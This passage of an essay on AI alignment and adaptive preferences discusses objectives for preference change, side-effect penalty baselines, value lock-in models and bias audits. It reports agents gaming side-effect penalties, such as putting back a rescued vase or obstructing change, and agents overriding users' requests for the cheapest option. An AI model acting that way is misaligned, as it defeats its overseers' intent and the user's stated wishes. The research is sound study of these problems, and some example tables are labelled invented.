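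| Privileged reward | One set that the developer considers correct | Somebody has to pick the set | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Often permits only inaction | Piecework | Piecework |

The paper concludes that every objective either risks causing influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be much use. In Asha's case, caution means that she keeps sewing, which is the result under five of the eight objectives whichever number is right. Under real-time or final reward, the system recommends the course only if it will leave her more satisfied than she is today. Privileged reward is the only objective under which the system can recommend the course even if she ends up less satisfied, and this requires the developer to have already decided that her later wants are the ones to trust.

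ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal and the most careful of the eight. A policy qualifies if it scores at least as high as the system doing nothing on every reward function the person could have. The system then picks a qualifying policy for which no alternative scores higher on one of these reward functions without scoring lower on another. This takes Asha's possible future wants into account, but it still rules out the course, which scores 20 on her present wants against 30 for doing nothing. Better-paid sewing would qualify easily. So a developer can consider all the wants Asha could have and still measure gains from the status quo. The Pareto criterion protected the contractor's $900 in the same way.

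The cautious objectives have some merit, since they are the ones that protect Bob. Carroll and colleagues also describe an AI personal trainer that could nudge a tired person into loving exercise. This example has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, but many people would welcome the influence. They conclude that it may be impossible to determine the right objective from the structure of the problem. Nussbaum drew a similar conclusion from SEWA's videos.

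*Constructive Alignment* also aims to govern how preferences change instead of satisfying them as they are. It separates short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Under its framework, a person's preferences should develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. The layers could help a system separate what Asha wants from what she values, as Sen does. The criteria for good development are less helpful for Hill's Deferential Wife, because she may endorse her preferences on reflection.

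### What the five-step totals depend on

Real-time reward adds up scores from before and after Asha's wants change, which makes sense only if she uses the same scale both times. If trying the course just makes her score more harshly, a life she now scores 5 might be better than one she used to score 6. Initial reward avoids this problem because it uses one set of wants throughout. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether such scores can be compared or added. They also warn that either self could exaggerate. Bob could overstate his objection to conspiracy theories enough to outweigh any later enjoyment, and the later Bob could exaggerate in return.

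The recommendation also depends on how quickly preferences change. If Asha needed three steps on the course before her wants shifted, her real-time total over five steps would be 4 + 4 + 4 + 8 + 8 = 28, and the system would recommend piecework even though the course eventually suits her much better. The course would tie with piecework over six steps and score higher only over seven or more. People who have lived with an exclusion for decades may well change slowly, so a system that plans only a few steps ahead would tend to leave them where they are.

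The calculation also assumes that the system knows exactly what Asha wants and how her wants would change, while real systems know far less. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since choosing an objective remains difficult even with perfect knowledge. But it also makes the model a weaker guide to particular products. They compare recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to real-time reward, and the usual training of chatbots on human ratings to final or myopic reward, but say that each comparison requires simplifications. A chatbot that scores well on single answers may never have learned to plan around a user's future wants, but it could still keep Asha sewing by giving her the answer she likes today.

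### Baselines for side effects

Several of the eight objectives compare the system's actions with doing nothing. Researchers who want to stop AI agents from causing accidental damage have looked closely at what such comparisons reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an agent its ordinary reward *r* minus a penalty for how far the state of the world *s* is from a baseline state *s′*:

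$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here *d* measures the distance, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts.

One possible baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer and the agent only has to reach a certain square. With two of the three distance measures they tried, the agent took the sushi off the belt on the way, because a customer eating it would have changed the world irreversibly. This baseline preserves things as the agent found them, even when other people are entitled to change them.

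If an AI system starts managing enrolment while the course still excludes women, and the council then votes to admit them, the system could have a reason to obstruct the reform. Krakovna and colleagues expect Shah and colleagues' method to interfere in a similar way when the world around it is changing, because the method also relies on the starting state.

Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. This baseline preserves the course events would have taken, so the agent no longer has a reason to touch the sushi, which the customer would have eaten anyway. In a second test, a vase was heading for the end of a belt, where it would break, and the agent earned a reward for rescuing it. With this baseline, many versions of the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back. They did this because a rescued vase was a lasting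 difference from the world in which the agent did nothing, and the agent was penalised for that difference until the vase broke.

The enrolment system would leave the council's vote alone under this baseline. But suppose it earns a reward for enrolling Asha, who would otherwise have gone on sewing. Once it has the reward, it could reduce its penalty by getting her to drop out.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised for a change only once, when it makes it, and has no reason to undo a rescue. All the agents that used this baseline left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe. The baseline preserves whatever would follow if the agent stopped now, including the results of its own earlier actions. If the system had wrongly turned Asha away last year, her absence would now be part of the baseline,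 and the penalty would give the system no reason to correct the mistake.

The choice of distance measure matters too. Some measures penalise every difference from the baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues note that these can hold back desirable change. Others penalise only lost possibilities, so the system need not incur a penalty for opening the course. Those possibilities are states of the world that the agent could bring about, whereas objectives based on human power count what Asha could do.

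The two baselines that compare the agent's actions with doing nothing don't penalise harms that would happen anyway. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it isn't penalised for spilling the passenger's coffee. Similarly, a system that leaves the course closed to women counts as having no impact if the course would have stayed closed anyway. This comparison is a sensible way to decide what damage the system caused, but it would be a poor way to decide whether the town is fair.

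### From one user to a whole population

For an AI system to make an unjust arrangement last longer, it usually has to affect more people than Asha. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everybody has a personal assistant. Three things move in the model: the user's values *V*, the assistant's picture of those values *M*, and the values *E* that best fit the current social environment. For a single user,

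$$\dot V=\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V),\qquad \dot M=\lambda(V-M)$$

The user's values drift towards the assistant's picture of them at a rate α and towards the environment at a rate *w*. The assistant updates its picture at a rate λ. Because the picture is built from the past, the assistant pulls the user's values back towards what they used to be.

If the environment moves steadily at speed *v*, the user ends up trailing it by

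$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v$$

With the paper's default settings (α and λ at 0.1, *w* at 0.05), the lag is 40*v*, twice the 20*v* it would be without the assistant's pull. The gap between the user and the assistant's picture of them is *v*/λ, or 10*v*, and doesn't depend on α, the strength of that pull. A stronger pull therefore leaves the user further behind without making the assistant seem more out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because users in the model stop relying on an assistant only when it no longer matches them.

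Lock-in here means a delay in adopting new values, which for a woman in her fifties can be as bad as never adopting them. If the environment changes once and then stays the same, the user eventually adopts the new values fully. At the default settings, closing 90% of the gap between the old and new values takes about 98 steps, compared with 46 for someone the assistant doesn't influence.

The model becomes more relevant to Asha's town when the environment responds to people in turn. Tomašev and colleagues let institutions move towards the population's average values at a rate κ, while an outside force such as new technology pushes for change at speed $v_{\text{exo}}$. The whole society then changes at the speed

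$$\frac{v_{\text{exo}}}{1+\frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}$$

When κ equals *w* and the assistants have no influence, society moves at half the speed of the outside push. With α at 0.1 it moves at a third of the push's speed, and with α at 0.4 at a sixth. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation, in which assistants hold back their users and the users hold back the institutions. This process would have to occur for advice to Asha and her neighbours to keep the course a place for men. The model shows how this could happen, but it isn't evidence that it does, because the result follows from assuming that assistants pull people towards their past values, and the modellers chose the size of that pull.

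Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should pull its user less strongly, and update its picture of them faster, when the user's values have fallen behind changes in the environment. This works well in their simulations, but they define a person's success as having values that fit the environment, whatever the environment is like. If the town turned against training women, it would count as progress for Asha to stop wanting the course, and the improved assistant would help her stop sooner. The researchers say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity, but in their equations Asha's resistance would count only as lost utility.

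## Studies of AI systems in use

Suppose an AI assistant tells Asha about sewing orders and a man in her town about the training course. The assistant may have learned to associate sewing with women from its training text, which would be stereotyping. It may have taken into account that Asha can't afford six months on lower pay, which would be adjusting to her circumstances. Or Asha may have told it that she doesn't want the course. If she stopped wanting it only because it excluded her, the assistant would be deferring to an adaptive preference.

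Gabriel's argument is mainly about deference. But deference, stereotyping and adjustment can all produce advice that looks the same, so researchers have to change one thing about the user at a time to find the cause. Most have changed the user's gender or wealth, which tests for stereotyping and adjustment.

### Salary advice for men and women

In October 2026, news reports such as WXYZ's *Interactive* (2026) warned that AI gives the same job candidate different salary advice depending on gender. The reports were based on *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), a study of 86,000 responses. In its first experiment, 6,000 open-ended requests for help with a job negotiation varied only in the candidate's gender, age and occupation. Salary targets for men were $2,408 higher on average.

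In the second experiment, only a first name and pronouns indicated gender. Four models answered 20,000 queries each, and all recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell in between.

The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. The odds of a higher ranking for remote or hybrid work were 2.3 times as high for women as for men, and the odds ratio for parental leave was almost as large. Stock options and relocation help ranked higher for men. Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The gender differences in the models' rankings closely matched these associations (the absolute rank correlation was 0.71).

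None of the candidates had mentioned children or what they wanted from a job, so the models weren't following stated preferences. The models may have been predicting preferences, since women may on average care more about flexible hours. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has revealed no preferences is discrimination even if the average is accurate. They add that workplaces and expected childcare help shape those preferences, and cite research in which the gender difference in stated preferences for family-friendly terms shrank when people saw the long-term cost in pay.

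This suggests that adapted wants could reach a system indirectly. If earlier women asked for flexible hours because they expected to do all the childcare, a model trained on what they wrote could apply that preference to a woman who hasn't adapted her own wants in this way. The audit can't establish that this happened, because the training text also contains what other people say about women. Comparing the models' rankings with women's own rankings would help to separate the two influences.

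The salary gap is harder to explain by preferences, since hardly anyone wants to be paid less for the same job. The models may have estimated what women currently earn and recommended asking for a little more. That would make present circumstances the baseline without involving adaptive preferences.

Earlier audits found similar patterns. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), users stated one fact about themselves, such as "I am a female", and asked what salary to request for a junior or senior job in Denver. Four models answered each version 30 times. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 (27.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Only 40 compared men with women. The rest compared ethnic groups, or expatriates, migrants and refugees, and refugees mostly got the lowest figures of those three.

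When Sorokovikova and colleagues told models to take on these identities themselves and answer exam questions, only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference. A developer who checked only exam scores would therefore have missed the differences in the models' advice.

*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) also varied the university that a ChatGPT user had attended. The average suggested salary was about $107,000 for Harvard, $96,000 for Eastern Michigan University, and $99,000 for Belford University, which the paper classes as a diploma mill. ChatGPT appears to have relied more on how a university's name sounds than on knowledge of what its graduates earn.

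### Recommendations for rich and poor users

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested what AI agents do with information about a user's money. They invented 32 people, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each Alex asked an agent to find a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan or a PhD programme in computer science. The agent searched the same 200 options for every Alex and recommended five. Depending on the condition, it could also read Alex's profile or emails.

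There were 325,000 runs across 13 models. Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to rich users in every domain where they produced enough valid results. For four of the models, the table shows how much more the average recommendation cost for rich users than for poor users when the agent could look up the whole profile.

| Model | Flight | Insurance, per month | PhD programme, per year |
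|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

These gaps come from the agents' use of financial information. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked that part of the profile, Claude Opus 4.8's gap on flights fell from $198 to $4. When they blocked employment information instead, the gap rose to $224. Agents could also work out a user's wealth from emails unrelated to travel.

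Most of the difference between rich and poor users came from the agent offering expensive things to the rich, as if it had estimated their willingness to pay. Compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user, one that did recommended flights that cost an average of $85 more for rich users and $51 less for poor users. It also steered rich users to insurance plans that cost $172 a month more, while the change for poor users was only $14 and could be due to chance. The gaps therefore don't mean that poor users always got worse options.

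The recommendations of PhD programmes are closer to what Gabriel fears. Agents tended to recommend higher-ranked programmes to rich users and fully funded ones to poor users, and here the information about Alex moved the poor users' recommendations further. Funding is important to someone without savings, but a student's present wealth then affects where she applies, which may affect what she earns for decades. An agent could reduce this risk by also looking for highly ranked programmes that offer funding.

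Priyanshu and colleagues also had users ask for the cheapest option. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights averaging $128 to poor users and $336 to rich ones, although a $91 ticket was available to both groups. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5 ($21) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($20). Stating a numerical limit, such as "under $200", nearly eliminated the gap for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

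In these runs, the agent put its own view of the user ahead of the user's request, which is almost the opposite of deferring to an adapted want. It could also involve stereotyping, because nobody had told the agent that rich people dislike cheap flights. Since every Alex was fictional, the study can't show whether real users would have accepted the recommendations or been happy with them.

### Tastes, approval and changing judgements

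An assistant that learns what somebody usually likes can also narrow what it offers them. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, asked 348 people to pick films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. AI agents then chose from the same lists for each person. A personalised agent used a summary of the person's past ChatGPT messages, and a generic agent had no information about them.

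The personalised agents chose from about as many genres as people did, but the items they chose were more alike (by 0.18 standard deviations). The generic agents chose more varied items than people did, but also much more popular ones. In further tests, agents narrowed the selection more when they chose one item at a time and when they knew the person's previous choices in the same category. An assistant that remembers two years of Asha's questions about sewing and suggests one job at a time would meet both conditions.

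Matz told CBS News, in *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, that AI tends to "play it safe within a user's preferences". This is deference to existing tastes, but a taste for thrillers, for example, is not an adaptation to injustice. Matz and colleagues also found that people who chose for themselves picked almost equally varied items whether the list was in random order or sorted by ChatGPT. Delegating a choice to an agent may therefore narrow it much more than reading the agent's suggestions does.

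In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They flagged conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. The most common severe problem was the risk of false beliefs, for instance when Claude confirmed a delusion. Severe risk of this kind appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

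Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own. The evidence for this was often that they expressed regret. The share was still above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings seem to reflect harm mainly when the user notices it, and someone who has adapted to an exclusion may not notice any harm.

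High ratings don't prove that training makes the problem worse, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite harmful influence. The share of harmful answers changed little, so the reward model did little to amplify or correct the problem.

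The study also wasn't designed to detect adapted wants. Sharma and colleagues count even a prisoner as empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. An assistant that found Asha more sewing orders would pass this test if she sincerely preferred sewing. An assistant that pressed her to value training might fail, because Sharma and colleagues think an AI risks disempowering users when it replaces their value judgements with its own, even if the aim is to help. This is a reasonable test for manipulation, but it doesn't consider how Asha came to have her values.

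Another problem with training on one snapshot of people's judgements is that the judgements change. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The 404 people they analysed each completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons over up to two weeks. Six comparisons came up repeatedly, and on average people departed from their usual answer to these 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was difficult.

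Inconsistent answers limit how well any model can predict them. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time and varies at random, a model that has learned their usual answer perfectly will still be wrong 20% of the time. If the variation is random, that error rate should stay the same over time. Keswani and colleagues trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable people, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four tests, which suggests that the variation in their answers was not purely random.

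Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired, and the researchers couldn't tell which from the choices alone. This matters for a developer who wants to avoid reward lock-in by retraining often, because new answers aren't necessarily better.

### Evidence that AI can widen options

Some trials suggest that AI can also unsettle people's plans. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes an experiment by Soh and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to think about their careers either by talking with a GPT-4o agent or by writing in an online journal. Both groups did the same activities over four days, but those who talked with the agent ended up less committed to their career plans.

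That is some evidence against the idea that assistants simply entrench what people already want. But people who become less committed to a plan don't necessarily have a better one. Asha might start to consider the course after such a conversation, or she might just become less happy with a job she is going to keep.

Other AI coaching mostly helps people pursue goals. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) reports a trial with 517 people, some of whom set career goals with a coach built on Claude. Two weeks later, they had made 0.33 standard deviations more progress than people who got no support, but not significantly more than people who answered similar questions in a written questionnaire. The coach's clearest advantage over the questionnaire was that people felt more accountable. Such a coach could help Asha finish the course if she wanted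 to, or sew more garments if she didn't.

There is a little evidence on aspirations themselves. In interviews for *SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* (2025), some students said using AI in class had made them more confident and raised their career expectations, while others reported little or no change. These were university students describing their own experience, so we can infer little from their accounts about people who have been shut out of education.

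Developers also have some control over these effects. GPT-5-nano often looked up the invented users' finances but barely used them when it recommended flights. Born and colleagues point out that a system could use personalisation to counteract stereotypes, for example by making sure women hear about stock options.

### How to test for deference to adapted wants

To detect deference, researchers would have to vary what a user says she wants and the reason she gives, while keeping her gender and circumstances the same. For example, they could ask an assistant "How can I earn more next year?" on behalf of various people in Asha's town and count how often it mentions the course. The results below are invented.

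| What the assistant knows about the user | Answers that mention the course |
|---|---|
| He is a man | 80% |
| She is a woman | 70% |
| She is a woman who earns $100 a week | 60% |
| She also says she doesn't want the course, because she tried it for a month and hated it | 20% |
| She instead says she doesn't want it, because it never took women and she stopped thinking about it | 20% |

The drop from 80% to 70% would be stereotyping, the drop from 70% to 60% would be adjustment to her income, and the fall to 20% would be deference to what she says she wants. The match between the last two rows matters most for Gabriel's argument. The assistant would be treating a want that came from exclusion exactly like one that came from experience, although the woman who has never tried the course has much more to learn from hearing about it. If the last figure were 55%, the assistant would be giving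 her want less weight without overriding it.

Most users won't explain their history this neatly, so researchers should also run the test with an assistant that has only a memory of past conversations. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* offers a way to score the results. It lists the suggestions that would be useful to each user, then measures how much more often a model leaves one out for people with some attribute, such as low income, than for everyone else. To apply this method to adapted wants, whoever draws up the list would have to ignore what the user says she wants. Otherwise they might leave the course off Asha's list because she doesn't want it, and the score wouldn't count the model's failure to suggest it.

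Audits with invented users can show that a system defers to stated preferences, but not that this changes anyone's life. Testing that would require a real place that has just stopped excluding women from a programme. Researchers could randomly assign women there to an assistant that remembers their past work, one that doesn't, or no assistant, and compare how many in each group enrol over the following year. If the true enrolment rates were 10% with the memory and 15% without it, they would need about 680 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

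Even this wouldn't settle whether AI advice makes the arrangement last longer, since that depends on whether the course still seems meant for men. Women also notice what their neighbours do, so researchers would have to assign whole towns to one assistant or the other. They would also have to follow the towns long enough to see whether girls who were too young to enrol at the start grow up wanting to.

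## Corrected preferences and publicly agreed standards

If an audit showed that an assistant defers to wants that came from exclusion, its developer would still have to decide what the assistant should follow instead. Many proposals rely on people's own judgements but include ways to improve them, such as informing people, leaving out suspect wants, asking again later or getting people to agree on rules.

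### Better information and filters

Informed preferences are one of Gabriel's six targets for AI systems. Suppose Asha thinks the course costs $2,000 and that its graduates earn no more than she does. In fact it is free, and they earn $50 a week more. If she stays away because of those beliefs, an adviser can change her mind by correcting them. But she may also have come to feel that classrooms are for other people. That feeling doesn't depend on the price or the pay, so she could learn every fact about the course and still not want to go.

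Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how developers could extend the approach by predicting what a person would want after thinking harder about their values. This would help if Asha values training and hasn't noticed that her dislike of the course conflicts with that value, but not if her values had also adapted to her circumstances.

It is also unclear what full information includes. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a theory based only on preferences can't be used to determine this. If full information includes knowing what a month on the course is like, Asha can get it only by spending a month there, which might change what she wants as well as what she knows. Someone would then have to choose between her earlier and later wants.

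Economists have a similar method for correcting choices, which treats departures from rational choice theory as mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises this common practice. The method would also miss adaptation, because Asha's choices can be consistent.

Another option is to leave some wants out of the calculation, which the political theorist Robert Goodin calls laundering preferences. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, notes that if we count only how much satisfaction people get, we can't distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging that person's sadism. The difficulty is choosing the filter. Suppose a council asks an AI system to summarise what 100 residents think about paying for extra places on the course for women:

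- 25 women want a place.
- 15 people don't want a place but think women should have the chance.
- 25 men oppose the places because they think women shouldn't study.
- 20 women oppose them because they lost interest in training while the course excluded them.
- 15 people would rather spend the money on roads.

| What the system leaves out | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 60 |
| All preferences about how other people should live | 25 | 35 |
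| Only the hostile ones | 40 | 35 |
| The hostile ones and the wants shaped by exclusion | 40 | 15 |

The filter in the second row removes the 15 supporters who care about fairness along with the 25 hostile men, although it looks the most neutral. Philosophers call both groups' preferences external. Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) also discusses personal preferences based on external ones. The 20 women may have preferences of this kind if they lost interest partly because the men disapproved.

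The residents can't settle which filter is right, because those who disagree about the places will probably disagree about the filter too. Removing the 20 women's answers also silences people whom the town has already treated badly, and it doesn't reveal what they would otherwise have wanted. Edelman and colleagues point out that corrections of this kind can exclude distorted preferences but don't supply better ones.

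A developer could weight people's answers differently instead of removing any. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people a system might harm most, who also tend to know most about the harm. When people seriously disagree, the developer might even follow whoever objects most strongly. That would protect people who resent how others treat them. But Jayamma, the brick carrier, did not protest, while her employer might have objected loudly to paying her more.

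### Asking again as values change

Freedman (2026) argues in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that developers need an efficient way to keep AI systems up to date. Freedman uses the example of a hypothetical AI system, built in 1956 and widely used, that researchers had aligned with the values of the time.

Freedman's method first learns a few reward functions, called bases, that capture the main ways in which people's preferences differ. Each person's own reward model is a weighted mixture of these bases. A "jury" of personal models ranks several possible answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. Later, the developer asks new people a small selection of the original questions, estimates their weights and adds them to the pool of jurors. This takes less work because the bases stay the same.

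Freedman tested the method on simulated jurors representing the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with each century's jurors given their own weights on six moral concerns, such as care, equality and authority. On a question about gender equality, each century's jury favoured a different answer. The sixteenth-century jury picked the same answer in all 200 random draws of jurors under each of the four voting rules Freedman used. When the jury included jurors from all three centuries, the most frequent winner depended on the voting rule. Freedman chose the weights by hand, so these results illustrate how the method works but aren't evidence about history.

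Freedman also proves a limit on how far a jury's values can be from the population's current values. If the jurors come from the last ω rounds of recruitment, and the population's values move by at most δ per round, then

$$\text{distance}\le\text{estimation error}+\text{sampling error}+\frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

With five rounds and a movement of 0.02 per round, the last term is 0.04. If nobody's values change, the term is zero. So a town where every woman has permanently given up on training is especially easy to track, and a jury that reproduced the women's resignation exactly would have no error.

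Asking again is still much better than relying on one old survey. If women in Asha's town start to want training after the course opens, new jurors can bring that change into the system. But the change may not register fully, because Freedman represents each person by the closest available mixture of the old bases. The limit on the error does not cover any part of their values that no such mixture can express. If the original survey never raised women's training, part of a new desire for it could be left out in this way.

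Freedman warns that the choice of jurors, questions and voting rule affects whose values count, and that the results could look democratic without being representative. The questions can also change people's preferences. As *Constructive Alignment* notes, people like a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. Asking Asha whether she would take a guaranteed place could make her consider the course for the first time. That might be good for her, but the developer can't justify choosing that question by pointing to what she wants now.

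### Advisers that reason with the user

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes a personal AI adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of the person they are now and one of the person they want to become. The adviser tries to close the gap between the two. If someone who wants to be a vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish their host has cooked, the adviser reminds them that they want to be a vegetarian.

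The user might reply that they no longer care about being a vegetarian. They could have changed their mind or be making an excuse, or the adviser could have misunderstood them from the start. An adviser that always accepts the new answer will indulge excuses, but rejecting it every time would hold people to values they have given up. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem and thinks the adviser should handle it by reasoning with the user. The adviser can point out conflicts between what the user says, hopes for and does, and the user can challenge the adviser's account of them.

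This would help Asha if she thinks training is worth having but says she doesn't want it, because the adviser would ask her about the conflict. It would help Hill's Deferential Wife less, because she may aspire to be even more devoted to her husband. Lang suggests that bad values tend not to survive self-examination. That may be true of some, but the Deferential Wife could examine hers carefully and keep them.

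Lang also has the adviser demand more explanation when a change of values is sudden, large and poorly motivated. Asha could easily explain a new interest in the course by saying it now admits women. But a woman who becomes dissatisfied with her life and can't yet say why would face more questions than one who stays resigned to it. The requirement thus favours the values people start with, even if they came from exclusion. Lang does allow that a value someone can't yet defend may develop into a better one, so a patient adviser could avoid the worst of this bias.

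Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, raises the political objection that personal advisers may stabilise domination by turning structural injustice into a matter of individual aspiration. Suppose the course starts before the first bus arrives, and forty women each ask an adviser how to get there. The advisers help each woman find a lift or become more organised, but nobody tells the council to run an earlier bus.

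Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that this depends on the user. Someone with political aims could use an adviser to understand politics better, while someone who seeks detachment might treat oppression as a psychological obstacle. This is a fair defence of personalisation in general, but it is weakest for people who have adapted, who may no longer see their situation as something politics could change.

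Lang's safeguard against manipulation makes the bus problem harder to solve. To keep companies and governments from steering users, the adviser takes in information only from its own user, so it wouldn't learn that 39 other women have the same problem unless Asha told it. Telling Asha about these women would not require pressing any political belief on her, because their shared problem is a fact about her town.

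Queloz also worries about the authority of an adviser that can cite 132 earlier occasions on which the user felt differently. Lang answers that so much evidence should be hard to resist, just as it would be from thirty friends or a diary. But if all 132 occasions date from the years when the course excluded Asha, they share a source of bias, and she would be right to give them much less weight than their number suggests.

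Queloz proposes three political constraints on personal advisers: preventing domination should come first, the public should be able to contest the norms that advisers use, and advisers should recognise that some civic burdens can't be personalised. Lang accepts the first two, with reservations about how much democratic control the second implies, but rejects the third because an adviser that pushed that belief on users would no longer be personalised.

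### Standards for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant follow standards for what a good assistant does, rather than its user's preferences. Such an assistant is unsure what the user wants and careful about applying preferences from one setting to another. It helps with hard choices without claiming to know the best option, and it allows for the user's values to change. It also refuses to harm other people for the user's benefit.

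By these standards, Asha's assistant should mention the course, because she can't make an informed choice if she doesn't know her options. But the standards leave a lot to judgement, such as whether to bring up the course again after she says no.

Edelman and colleagues want systems to use more detailed representations of people's values, which they call thick models of value. These models record why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values, so that systems don't treat an addiction or a passing fashion as a value. In one such method, by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone might begin with a slogan, but on reflection say that the girl should be able to talk to trusted mentors. People then judge whether a person becomes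 wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers combine these judgements into a "moral graph".

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging evidence that people can accept a result they didn't choose. But people can also consider an unfair process fair, especially if they have learned to expect little.

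Thick models could help an assistant see that Asha cares about hours that fit around her family, and ask whether the course could offer them. These models deliberately constrain the form of values and let people decide the content, so the Deferential Wife's devotion could still qualify as a value. The moral graph offers a way to challenge it, because other people can say that someone becomes wiser by also caring about her own interests. But if most people in her community think deference is wiser, the graph will record that instead.

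### Bargaining from unequal positions

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people an AI system affects should negotiate its standards. They recognise that an agreement may be unfair if the parties start from unfair positions, and that society may need new institutions to make free agreement possible. But even an equal starting position may not make the agreement fair if some of the parties have adapted their preferences to their circumstances.

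Suppose Asha and her contractor must agree how to share the $100 a week that the planning app saves them. John Nash's bargaining solution, a standard model in game theory, picks the split that maximises the product of their gains compared with having no deal. If Asha gets *a* dollars, the contractor gets 100 − *a*. With no deal, each gets nothing, except in the second row of the table.

| | What the solution maximises | Contractor | Asha |
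|---|---|---|---|
| Equal positions, and each dollar matters equally | *a*(100 − *a*) | $50 | $50 |
| The contractor could get $60 without Asha | *a*(40 − *a*) | $80 | $20 |
| Equal positions, but extra dollars matter less and less to Asha | √*a* (100 − *a*) | $67 | $33 |

Asha loses in the second row because the contractor can do without her, and in the third because she is easier to satisfy. Halving all her scores wouldn't change the result, so the solution doesn't penalise her just for wanting everything less strongly. It gives her less when her interest in further gains falls off quickly, which is one form adaptation could take.

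Adaptation can also affect what people bargain over. If the contractor would pay $5 to stop the assistant from mentioning the course, and Asha sees no value in hearing about it, she may accept $1. Both get what they want, but her daughter, who uses the same assistant, may never hear about the course.

Edelman and colleagues propose AI intermediaries that negotiate for thousands of consumers at once and pay suppliers according to how much the consumers benefit. A similar organisation for home workers could address the second row, because a contractor can replace Asha much more easily than they can replace every seamstress in town. The organisation wouldn't address the third row if it measured benefit only by what the workers had come to value.

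Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a stricter test, which requires developers to justify standards to everyone on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This is a better answer to adaptation, because Asha could reasonably reject an assistant that hid the course from women even if she wouldn't actually object to it. But someone then has to judge which objections are reasonable, and a survey of her present wants can't settle that. Having an AI system simulate the negotiation wouldn't help either if the system learned from such surveys.

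### Preference-based training as non-ideal justice

Developers can't wait for everyone to agree on what justice requires. In a 2026 article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Pattison argues that a strength of preference-based training is that it doesn't require such agreement. Political philosophers in the tradition of John Rawls first describe a perfectly just society, then use it to guide reform. Non-ideal theorists start with present injustices and try to reduce them. Pattison thinks developers take the non-ideal approach when they reduce obvious harms, keep revising their models and ask people to compare answers.

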